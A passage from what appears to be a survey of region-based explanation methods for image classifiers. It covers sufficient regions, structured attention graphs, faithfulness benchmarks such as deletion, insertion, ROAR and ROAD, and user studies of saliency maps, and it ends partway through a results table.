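Different classifiers can need different parts of the same photo. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. The average sufficient region ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25% for an Inception network. In a photo of a seashell, ResNet152 needed a completely different area from the other networks shown. All 15 networks needed larger regions on average for images they misclassified. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which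 finds sufficient regions by optimising a soft mask, also reports that they often differ between types of network. A sufficient region for one classifier is therefore weak evidence of what another needs, even if both give the right label.

### Why one sufficient region may not be enough

Showing only the husky's face would correctly identify a region that is sufficient for the prediction. It would also suggest that covering the face changes the label, which is false because the body is sufficient too. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) investigated how often more than one region is sufficient.

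Researchers in one study divided each photo into 49 squares and looked for minimal sets of squares that were enough to keep at least 90% of the original class score. They used a beam search, which builds several sets in parallel by adding one square at a time and keeping the most promising sets. For about 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, ten squares or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image, were enough to meet the 90% threshold.

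Shitole and colleagues' counts of such sets are hard to reconcile. They report an average of 1.87 sets per photo when the sets share no squares. But in their breakdown for the same search, 79% of photos have only one set and 15% have two, which implies an average closer to 1.2.

Later work gives stronger evidence that multiple sufficient regions are common. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduced MultEX, which moves a circular window over ReX's responsibility map, enlarges it until the pixels inside produce the original label, then removes unnecessary pixels. On 3,923 ImageNet photos and a ResNet50, it found at least two non-overlapping regions in 48% of photos when each region had to keep the top label and 90% of the original score, and in 92% when each had to keep only the top label. Much of the apparent redundancy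 therefore depends on accepting regions that keep less than 90% of the score.

One of MultEX's examples is a photo of a tennis player labelled "racket". Two sufficient regions included part of the racket and scored about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts and scored 0.25. A method that stopped after the first region would have missed this suspicious association between the shorts and the label. The result doesn't prove that the shorts mattered when the racket was visible, but it gives a user something specific to test.

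Chockler and colleagues object to thresholds that require a region to keep a fraction of the original score but not the top label. If the original score is low, a region can keep 90% of it while another class scores higher. In their test of Shitole and colleagues' method, the explained class came first for 94% of the regions found at the 90% setting, but for only 2% when they lowered the required fraction to 1%. Requiring both the top label and a reasonable score avoids both this problem and the washbasin problem.

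*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps the 90% rule and beam search but replaces the squares with SLIC superpixels.

### Structured attention graphs and their user study

A long list of sufficient regions would be hard to read, so Shitole and colleagues arrange up to three of them in a structured attention graph. Each region is at the top with its class score. The versions below it each have one square removed and are also shown with their scores. The graph continues downwards until the scores fall below 40%.

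The graph can show how pieces of evidence combine. A network labelled a photo of a seashore "shopping cart" because a fence in it resembled one. The fence alone scored 52% and the fence with its reflection scored more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough.

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. One group saw the graphs, one saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, and one saw heat maps from I-GOS, a mask-optimisation method. For each of ten photos, participants saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they expected the classifier to score higher for the original class. The graph group averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and an expected 5 from guessing.

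A later summary, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% without an explanation to 86%, while neither heat map made a significant difference. People using the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas people using the heat maps were about equally confident either way.

Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs. Students did worse without the feature that highlighted the relevant parts of the graph, and also when they saw only the sufficient regions at the top. They still did better with the unhighlighted graph than with either heat map, which suggests that the scores for partly hidden regions were useful in themselves.

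This is good evidence that the graphs help people predict what happens when parts of a photo are hidden. But the task closely matches what the graphs contain, and a heat map does not give scores for combinations of regions. The study used only ten photos and did not ask participants to predict the classifier's behaviour on new ones. The graphs also took longer to read.

### Weak, diffuse and negative evidence

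A threshold can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in the explanation. Under the 90% rule, a sufficient region of the husky photo must score at least 0.81. The face and snow together score 0.85 and qualify, but the body and snow score 0.80 and do not. A structured attention graph would therefore start from the face and snow alone and would not show that the body can almost replace the face. Lowering the requirement to 88% would add the body and snow.

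An importance threshold can hide diffuse evidence even when that evidence accounts for most of the score. Suppose one superpixel has a LIME weight of 0.10 and fifty others have weights of 0.016 each. A threshold of 0.05 shows only the first, although the other fifty together contribute 0.80. Reporting the share of the total weight that is shown, in this case 11%, would warn the user that most of the evidence is hidden.

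Weights can mislead when regions are redundant. A more direct check is to run the classifier on two altered images, one with only the displayed regions visible and one with only those regions hidden. If a map of the husky photo displays only the snow, this check shows that the map leaves out the stronger evidence.

A display that shows only supporting regions omits negative evidence. In the washbasin photo, the pixels outside the complete region lowered the score from 0.757 to 0.60, so a user who wants to know why the classifier wasn't more confident needs to see them. Ranking regions by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, would include this evidence, but the display must then mark which regions support the class and which count against it.

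## How faithfulness is defined and tested

People who call an explanation faithful may be making any of three claims:

- **Fit:** the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores on altered images.
- **Ranking:** the order of the regions matches what happens to the class score when someone hides them.
- **Learning:** the map shows what the classifier learned from its training data.

A surrogate can fit well and still rank the regions differently from a test that hides them one at a time. With equal sample weights, LIME's surrogate for the husky photo accounts for 79% of the variation in the class score across all eight masks. It ranks the snow last, but hiding only the snow lowers the score more than hiding only one of the other two regions.

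Even a correct ranking may not show what the classifier learned. Suppose a classifier uses the snow only to judge how bright the light is, and adjusts its reading of the fur to match. Hiding the snow would change the husky score even though the classifier had not learned to associate huskies with snow. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, call such a feature a suppressor, because it carries no information about the class but helps the model read another feature that does. A map that gives the snow a high score would correctly show the effect of hiding it, but a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

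### Testing the fit on new masks

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation mimics the classifier. Testing a surrogate's fidelity means comparing its predictions with the classifier's on the samples used to fit it. This comparison can overstate fidelity when the surrogate was fitted to few samples.

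The surrogate fitted to only four husky masks, one with everything visible and three with a single region visible, is an extreme case. It matches those four scores exactly. On the other four masks it does badly:

| Regions kept | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Face and body | 0.70 | 0.975 |
| Face and snow | 0.85 | 0.575 |
| Body and snow | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.275 |

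The average error is 0.25, even though the fit on the original masks was perfect. A user can run the same check on a real photo by sampling extra masks and leaving them out of the regression.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion test the ranking. Samek and colleagues had already proposed removing pixels in order of importance, starting from either end of the ranking, and Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into the two scores that most later papers report:

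- Deletion starts with the whole photo and hides pixels or regions from most to least important. A good ranking makes the class score fall early, so a lower result is better.
- Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores them in the same order. A good ranking makes the class score rise early, so a higher result is better.

Each result is the area under the curve of the class score against the share of the photo hidden or restored. If h_0 is the class score at the start and h_n the score after n equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives

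area = (h_0/2 + h_1 + … + h_(n−1) + h_n/2) / n.

Occlusion ranks the regions of the husky image in the order snow, face, body. Hiding them in that order lowers the classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.60 and then 0.10, so the deletion score is (0.45 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.05)/3 = 0.60. Restoring them in the same order raises the classifier's score from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.85 and then 0.90, which gives an insertion score of 0.52. LIME with equal sample weights ranks the regions face, body, snow and does better on both tests, with a lower deletion score (0.50) and a higher insertion score (0.62).

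With only three regions, we can score every possible order:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Face, body, snow (LIME) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Body, face, snow | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Snow, face, body (occlusion) | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Snow, body, face | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Face, snow, body | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Body, snow, face | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A random order would average 0.59 on both tests, so occlusion does slightly worse than chance on deletion and clearly worse on insertion. Its three measurements are still correct, but the tests hide regions cumulatively, and occlusion never measured the effect of hiding two regions together.

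The best order also differs between the two tests, because the face and body are redundant. Hiding both of them first gives the best deletion score, while revealing the face and then the snow gives the best insertion score but the second-worst deletion score. When evidence is redundant, no single ranking may be best on both tests, so a method that scores well on one and poorly on the other is not necessarily inconsistent.

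Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the two tests. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, since a good classifier can often infer what is in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred photo, because the shape of a region revealed on a plain canvas can itself influence the classifier, as when an oval piece of a photo might make it report a balloon.

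### What the benchmarks found

The table's results come from two comparisons that tested ResNet50 on ImageNet photos, one by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018 and one by Novello and colleagues in 2022. The later comparison used 1,000 photos and did not include the sliding window. Its Grad-CAM figures are for a variant, Grad-CAM++.

| Method | Deletion, 2018 | Insertion, 2018 | Deletion, 2022 | Insertion, 2022 |
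|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.124 | 0.497 |

RISE beat LIME on both tests in both years. LIME was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM in 2018, but in 2022 it was behind Grad-CAM++ on both tests, and its deletion score was worse than that of plain gradients (0.158). Novello and colleagues used a different software library, and LIME's results depend heavily on settings that vary between libraries.

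Scores from different papers are not comparable. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports a deletion score of 0.411 for RISE with ResNet50 on ImageNet, nearly four times the original figure, and a score of 0.256 under a modified deletion test. These differences are much larger than the gaps between methods within one comparison.

Li and colleagues ran the insertion test on two other photo collections but did not include LIME. RISE scored best with VGG16, and Grad-CAM scored best with ResNet50. Occlusion scored worse than RISE, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. A map that traces outlines can apparently score well on insertion, perhaps because restoring an object's edges first makes it recognisable. A good insertion score is therefore weak evidence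 that a map reflects the particular network it is supposed to explain.

Researchers still use these tests. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a newer type of vision network, hides pixels from 1,000 photos, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and scores the area between the two resulting curves. Its main test uses a mean-colour fill chosen in advance, which prevents researchers from picking whichever fill favours their method. A second test repeats the comparison with blur.

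### The circularity objection

Occlusion, RISE and LIME rank regions by hiding them, and the deletion and insertion tests then score the ranking by hiding regions again. If a grey patch over the snow lowers the husky score only because the patch looks strange, occlusion will rank the snow highly, and a deletion test with grey patches will appear to confirm that ranking. Greedy search and similar methods overlap with the tests even more, because they choose the ranking by nearly the same measure that the tests use.

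The objection matters less if the claim is only about what happens when someone hides regions with that fill. Hiding regions is then the right test, although it should use combinations the method has not already tried. Methods that hide regions also don't always score better on these tests. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM, which hides nothing, beat the sliding window on both tests and both networks. The objection is much more serious when researchers treat a good deletion score as evidence of what the classifier learned.

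Altered images look unfamiliar to the classifier, which makes the problem worse because damage unrelated to the evidence can change the class score. In one of Li and colleagues' insertion tests, restoring a few more pixels raised the score for "aeroplane" from nearly zero to nearly one. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds random masking as a control and concludes that a falling score reflects both the information lost and the disruption caused by isolated holes.

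A more natural fill reduces the disruption but may not remove it. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small changes fool a network without removing much evidence, and notes that occlusion did not have this problem.

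### Retraining the classifier: ROAR and ROAD

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, respond to the problem by training new classifiers on the altered images. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most important pixels in each image with the mean colour.
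3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with different shares of pixels, training five networks each time to average out chance differences.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels probably contained information that the remaining pixels could not replace. The images' odd appearance is a less likely cause, because the new network was trained on many images with missing pixels.

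When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photos reached 63.5%, so most of the fall without retraining came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from a lack of usable information.

ROAR was also tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The test deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

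On real photos, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion, LIME, RISE or Grad-CAM.

Other researchers have applied ROAR to methods that hide parts of the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it on CIFAR-10 and found that Extremal Perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than its own method. *GANMEX* (2020) compared explanations of why a network predicted one class rather than another and found that a version of occlusion with generated fills did best overall.

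However, ROAR measures retrained networks, not the one that produced the maps. As *GANMEX* points out, it is therefore more a test of which features matter in the dataset. This is a particular problem when features are redundant. If researchers removed the face from every husky photo and retrained, the new network could learn to rely on the body and remain accurate. ROAR would then suggest that the face was unimportant, even if the original network had relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

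A second problem is that the shape or position of the removed area can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or right of an image, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. An accurate map leads the test to remove the object, but the retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the removed area. The network's accuracy stays high, so the test gives the accurate map a poor score.

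They express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, which the third can offset. But when the masked region is obvious, the network can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

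Rong and colleagues therefore make the hole harder to detect by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. With this fill, retraining made no significant difference to the results, so their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), skips retraining and saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also makes the ranking of methods depend less on whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first.

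Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a finished map without using the network or the data often improved its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the network. They traced the improvement to ROAR's bias towards blurry masks and saw a similar pattern in ROAD. The CIFAR-10 comparison in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* fits this finding, because smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought them level with those from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations.

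Because each test favours something different, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes ranking methods across many settings at once. The top rank is then less likely to depend on one convenient setting, but averaging cannot remove a bias that all the settings share.

### Classifiers with a known answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know which parts of an image should matter. Li and colleagues extended an earlier benchmark by pasting 53 kinds of object onto 100 kinds of scene in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A faithful map should give the pasted object more importance for the first network than for the second.

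All five methods that Li and colleagues tested passed this basic check, but their ranking depended on the measure. Grad-CAM had the largest difference in average importance, partly because it gives higher scores overall. When they instead compared the object's share of each map's total importance, Grad-CAM ranked last on ResNet50. They left out occlusion and RISE because computing maps for almost 379,000 test images would have taken too long. They warn that rankings from artificial images may not apply to other data.

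The known answer in such a test describes the task, not necessarily how the trained network solves it. A network trained to name scenes does not need the pasted object, but the object might still affect its output.

Using a hand-written function instead of a trained network removes that uncertainty, as in Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis of LIME with a shape detector. Researchers still have to decide what the right scores are. LIME and occlusion score that detector's superpixels very differently, and each set of scores is correct under its method's definition. Simple functions can therefore show what a method measures, but not how well it works on a large network.

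### The pointing game

In the pointing game, which Cooper and colleagues used to test HiPe, a method's score is the share of its maps whose brightest point falls inside the labelled object. The scoring doesn't involve hiding any part of the image.

In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison on the VOC photo collection, RISE scored 87% with VGG16, while the best method that used the network's internals scored 80%. With ResNet50, RISE scored 89%, slightly below the 91% scored by an earlier method related to Grad-CAM.

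Petsiuk and colleagues, like Cooper and colleagues, object that a faithful map counts as a miss if the evidence lies outside the object. In the husky photo, occlusion would miss because its top region is the snow, while LIME would score a hit because its top region is the face, although both measured the classifier correctly.

Li and colleagues add that when a map misses the object, the explanation method may have failed to find the evidence or the classifier may not have recognised the object, and the pointing game score doesn't show which. They also object that the test uses only one point from each map. When they instead measured how much of each map's bright area lay inside the object, RISE fell from near the top of the ranking to last.

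### Do maps follow learned evidence or conspicuous features?

Clark and colleagues tested whether maps show what a network learned. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 cat photos from 4,800 dog photos, with a pale, translucent watermark added in one of three ways:

- In the informative version, the watermark appeared on 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos.
- In the uninformative version, it appeared on half the photos of each animal.
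- In the last version, no training photo had a watermark.

Clark and colleagues measured how often a network correctly ranked a random cat photo against a random dog photo. Guessing would score 50%. The networks trained on the informative version scored 92% on photos with the same pattern of watermarks but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they were clearly using it. The networks trained on the uninformative version scored about 89% on both sets.

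Clark and colleagues then made maps for the same test photos with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole photo. If maps show what a network learned, this ratio should be much higher for networks that learned to use the watermark than for those that learned it was uninformative.

The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was visible and about 1 when it was not, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether training had made the watermark informative accounted for only 2 to 3%. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained on images without watermarks. They also resembled the output of an edge detector that had no access to the network.

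A second experiment used 30,000 photos of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images instead. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter photos, whether or not brightness had helped the network distinguish the classes.

The five methods were Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), all of which pass information backwards through the network. Clark and colleagues did not test occlusion, LIME, RISE, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM. The result is strong evidence against using the tested methods to find shortcuts in this kind of network, but it doesn't necessarily apply to methods that hide regions.

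One of their checks does suggest a connection. When they reversed the colour scale, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three training versions. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP compare a photo with a baseline of zeros, which is black on the ordinary scale and white on the reversed one, so a pale watermark is close to the baseline only on the reversed scale. LIME has a similar weakness, because it gives little weight to a region that resembles its fill.

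The measure may also overstate how similar the maps are. It ignores the sign of each pixel's score, so a watermark whose positive and negative scores cancel out looks as important as one that consistently supports "dog". Occlusion would measure the effect of removing the whole watermark, which might differ more between the networks. Networks trained without watermarks scored 90% on clean photos and 87% when half the photos had a watermark, so the unfamiliar watermark affected some predictions. A map that highlights it could therefore be right about the output and still mislead someone looking for learned shortcuts.

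Clark and colleagues tested one network design and used default settings. They also note earlier evidence that people can deliberately manipulate such explanations.

Many of the tests in this field leave out the methods that hide regions:

| Test | Occlusion | LIME | RISE | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
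| ROAR, Hooker and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pasted objects, Li and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watermarks, Clark and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Similar predictions, different maps

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* tested occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not RISE. Its networks predict people's authenticity ratings for AI-generated images rather than classifying the images. The data are average ratings from 25 people for 1,367 images. The study took six networks already trained on other images, kept their weights fixed and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. It repeated this ten times per network with different random starting points and data splits.

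The networks' predictions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63. Barlow Twins (0.62) and DenseNet161 (0.63) did best. Because people's ratings varied, the highest possible correlation was about 0.82.

Ten retrained versions of the same network usually produced similar maps, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. All ten had the same fixed weights and differed only in the small part added on top, so this similarity is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

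Maps from different networks agreed much less. Correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and generally low for LIME. For occlusion they were close to zero on average, except for 0.35 between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19. Chance variation in LIME's masks probably cannot explain its low agreement, because its maps were much more consistent across versions of the same network. Occlusion's result is harder to interpret because the method included squares only three pixels wide. According to the study, such fine, unsmoothed maps may correlate poorly even when they highlight similar areas.

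The networks' maps can differ and all still be faithful, because the networks may use different evidence. The study found signs that they did. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity largely by detecting quality. After accounting for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no remaining relationship with authenticity, while those of the other four had a weak one. Even a faithful map from one successful network is therefore poor evidence of which parts of an image people use.

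The study also shows that a LIME surrogate can fit a model well and still produce a different map from occlusion. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73. Occlusion was too slow to use widely on this averaged model, so the study tested LIME as a faster substitute. LIME's surrogates accounted for about 60 to 70% of the variation in the model's output on altered images, but their maps correlated with the occlusion maps at only 0.5 to 0.6. The study concluded that LIME could not replace occlusion for this model. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the two methods were set up, because LIME hid about 30% of the superpixels at a time and filled them with the image's mean colour, while occlusion blacked out one small square at a time.

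## What studies with people have found

The best-known study of whether region explanations help people is the husky-and-wolf test by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

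The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

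| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but the study had no control group. Some students may have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. A group that saw the photos twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from LIME. The bias was also easy to find, because the classifier used little besides the background and most people can recognise snow.

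Later studies have given people quite different tasks, from rating explanations to using them to decide whether a prediction is right. An explanation that helps with one task may be useless for another.

### Which explanations people prefer

In the *Beyond Pixels* user study, 87 crowd workers rated LIME explanations of 20 photos on a scale of 1 to 5. Each photo had five explanations, which differed in how the photo was divided into regions. DSEG-LIME used a foundation model, and the other four used superpixel algorithms tuned to give a similar number of regions. The last two columns show automatic tests on the full set of 100 photos, which includes these 20.

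| Source of regions | Average rating | Rated best | Prediction kept with only the explanation visible | Prediction changed with the explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | 4.16 | 60% | 77% | 72% |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 15% | 71% | 43% |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 9% | 74% | 39% |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 12% | 79% | 44% |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 5% | 68% | 33% |

The workers clearly preferred DSEG-LIME, and hiding its regions also changed the prediction most often, perhaps partly because its explanations covered more of the photo. Among the lower-ranked methods, the workers preferred Felzenszwalb to watershed, although watershed did better on one automatic test and about as well on the other.

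Ratings like these measure how plausible an explanation looks. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the risk of confirmation bias. If a map highlights the object people would use to classify the image, they may conclude that the network uses it too. This mistake is easier to make when regions follow whole objects.

### Naming what a map highlights

In another kind of test, people see only part of a photo and try to identify the object in it. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, ran this test as an online game with 102 photos from 17 classes, such as bald eagle, horse and school bus. Each round started with an almost black image. The game revealed more pixels every four seconds, starting with the ones a map ranked highest, and players had a minute to type the correct class. 76 people registered, and players completed 3,836 rounds.

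Two of the maps explained a ResNet-50, one made by occlusion with 32-pixel black squares and the other by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A third came from ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a photo with learned examples called prototypes. The human baseline came from an earlier game, ClickMe, in which people marked the parts they thought most useful for recognising the object.

| Map | Rounds with the object recognised | Average pixels revealed |
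|---|---|---|
| People's choices (ClickMe) | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the three methods give people a nearly equal understanding. Consistent with this, players needed similar numbers of pixels with occlusion, LRP and ClickMe in the rounds where they succeeded. But players failed more often with occlusion, and their success rate was 13 percentage points lower than with ProtoPNet. The game's rules may explain part of that gap, because rounds with ProtoPNet could reveal up to a sixth of the photo, while rounds with occlusion often stopped at a tenth.

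Of the three methods, occlusion let people recognise the object from the fewest pixels on 50 of the 102 photos. Its maps correlated only weakly, and sometimes slightly negatively, with the ClickMe maps, so people can recognise an object from parts they would not have chosen themselves.

The game cannot show whether a map is faithful. In the husky photo, occlusion would reveal the snow first, and a person could not name the dog's breed from snow alone. Dawoud and colleagues also warn that showing only the highest-ranked 10 to 15% of a photo may hide signs that the classifier relies on an artefact.

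In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues gave people and a network the same fragments of 60 photos of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, showing only 5% of each photo. They chose the fragments in four ways: using people's eye movements, outlines people had drawn, Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which scores regions with Integrated Gradients.

In the first experiment, 24 people in Dresden decided whether each fragment matched a label such as "lighthouse". Another 24 did a harder version in which the wrong label was always similar to the right one, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows how often people made mistakes in the harder version.

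| Source of fragment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

People did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on objects, but much worse on indoor scenes. Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill and missed the more distinctive top. In indoor scenes, Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI picked out areas with clear edges, such as chair seats or computer monitors that looked like plain dark squares.

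Müller and colleagues then gave the fragments to the same ResNet-152 that the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps explained. For objects, the network's top five predictions included the correct class on 80% of the drawn outlines, 50% of the XRAI fragments, 35% of the eye-movement fragments and 30% of the Grad-CAM fragments. Each percentage is based on 20 photos, so one photo changes it by 5 points.

Both people and the network did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on objects. The eye-movement fragments were easy for people but hard for the network. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with scattered blobs on a black background, which fits the evidence that scattered holes can disturb a classifier. That trouble may also help explain why the network did better with people's outlines than with explanations of its own predictions.

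In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment depicted its class, from 1 to 10. Their ratings largely matched the error rates. XRAI scored 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for indoor scenes, while Grad-CAM scored 6.7 and 7.2. Ratings can therefore be a good guide to how easily people recognise what a map shows, but not to whether the classifier used it.

### Detecting a deliberate bias

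Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether people could find a bias that the researchers had put into a model. They trained three cat-and-dog classifiers, each on a different set of biased photos. Every cat was on a cushion in the first set, every dog was with a grid in the second, and every cat was with a person in the third. They showed 34 volunteers five explained photos for each model and each of ten explanation methods, and asked what the highlighted regions referred to. More than half of the volunteers were not AI experts.

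The next table gives the percentage of participants who named the bias. Tree-CaOC is an xAiTrees variant that builds its regions from edges, and IG-Tree-CaOC builds them from Integrated Gradients. ACE searches for visual concepts that matter across many photos.

| Method | Cushions | Grids | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5.9% | 0% | 32.4% |
| LIME | 5.9% | 5.9% | 35.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0% | 0% | 11.8% |
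| ACE | 0% | 44.1% | 5.9% |
| Tree-CaOC | 18.8% | 46.9% | 36.4% |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | 0% | 26.5% | 39.4% |

Each volunteer accounts for about 3 percentage points. The figures in the last column correspond to 12 of 34 people for LIME, 12 of 33 for Tree-CaOC, and 11 people for occlusion. These differences are too small to separate the methods. Tree-CaOC's advantage on grids is much more convincing, with 15 people naming the bias, compared with two for LIME and none for occlusion.

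Rodrigues and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that Tree-CaOC had the best results for all three biases. IG-Tree-CaOC did slightly better than Tree-CaOC at helping people name the bias involving humans. On a looser measure, which also counted answers that mentioned the background, ACE scored 61.7% on grids and Tree-CaOC 59.4%, and the two tree methods tied on the bias involving humans.

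Nearly every participant judged all ten methods on the same photos, so a revealing map from one method could have helped them interpret a vague map from another. The study also had no condition without maps. It counted "the animal" as a wrong answer, although a model trained only on cats with cushions may still have learned something about cats. A map that highlights the cat could therefore be faithful to the model and still count as a failure.

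### Predicting the classifier's output

A stricter test of understanding is whether people can predict the classifier's output for a new photo. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 crowd workers. Participants first studied photos with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, importance maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for new photos without seeing any maps, because a map could have revealed the answer.

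Each participant worked on one of three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves:** find out that the classifier relies on the background.
- **Leaves:** learn how the classifier separates two kinds of leaf that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- **ImageNet errors:** work out when the classifier makes mistakes, using a set of photos in which half of the predictions were wrong.

For each task, Colin and colleagues kept about 30 participants per group after removing uncooperative ones. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, which did not depend on the classifier. The table averages accuracy over three sessions, and guessing would score about 50%.

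| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Conspicuous areas (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
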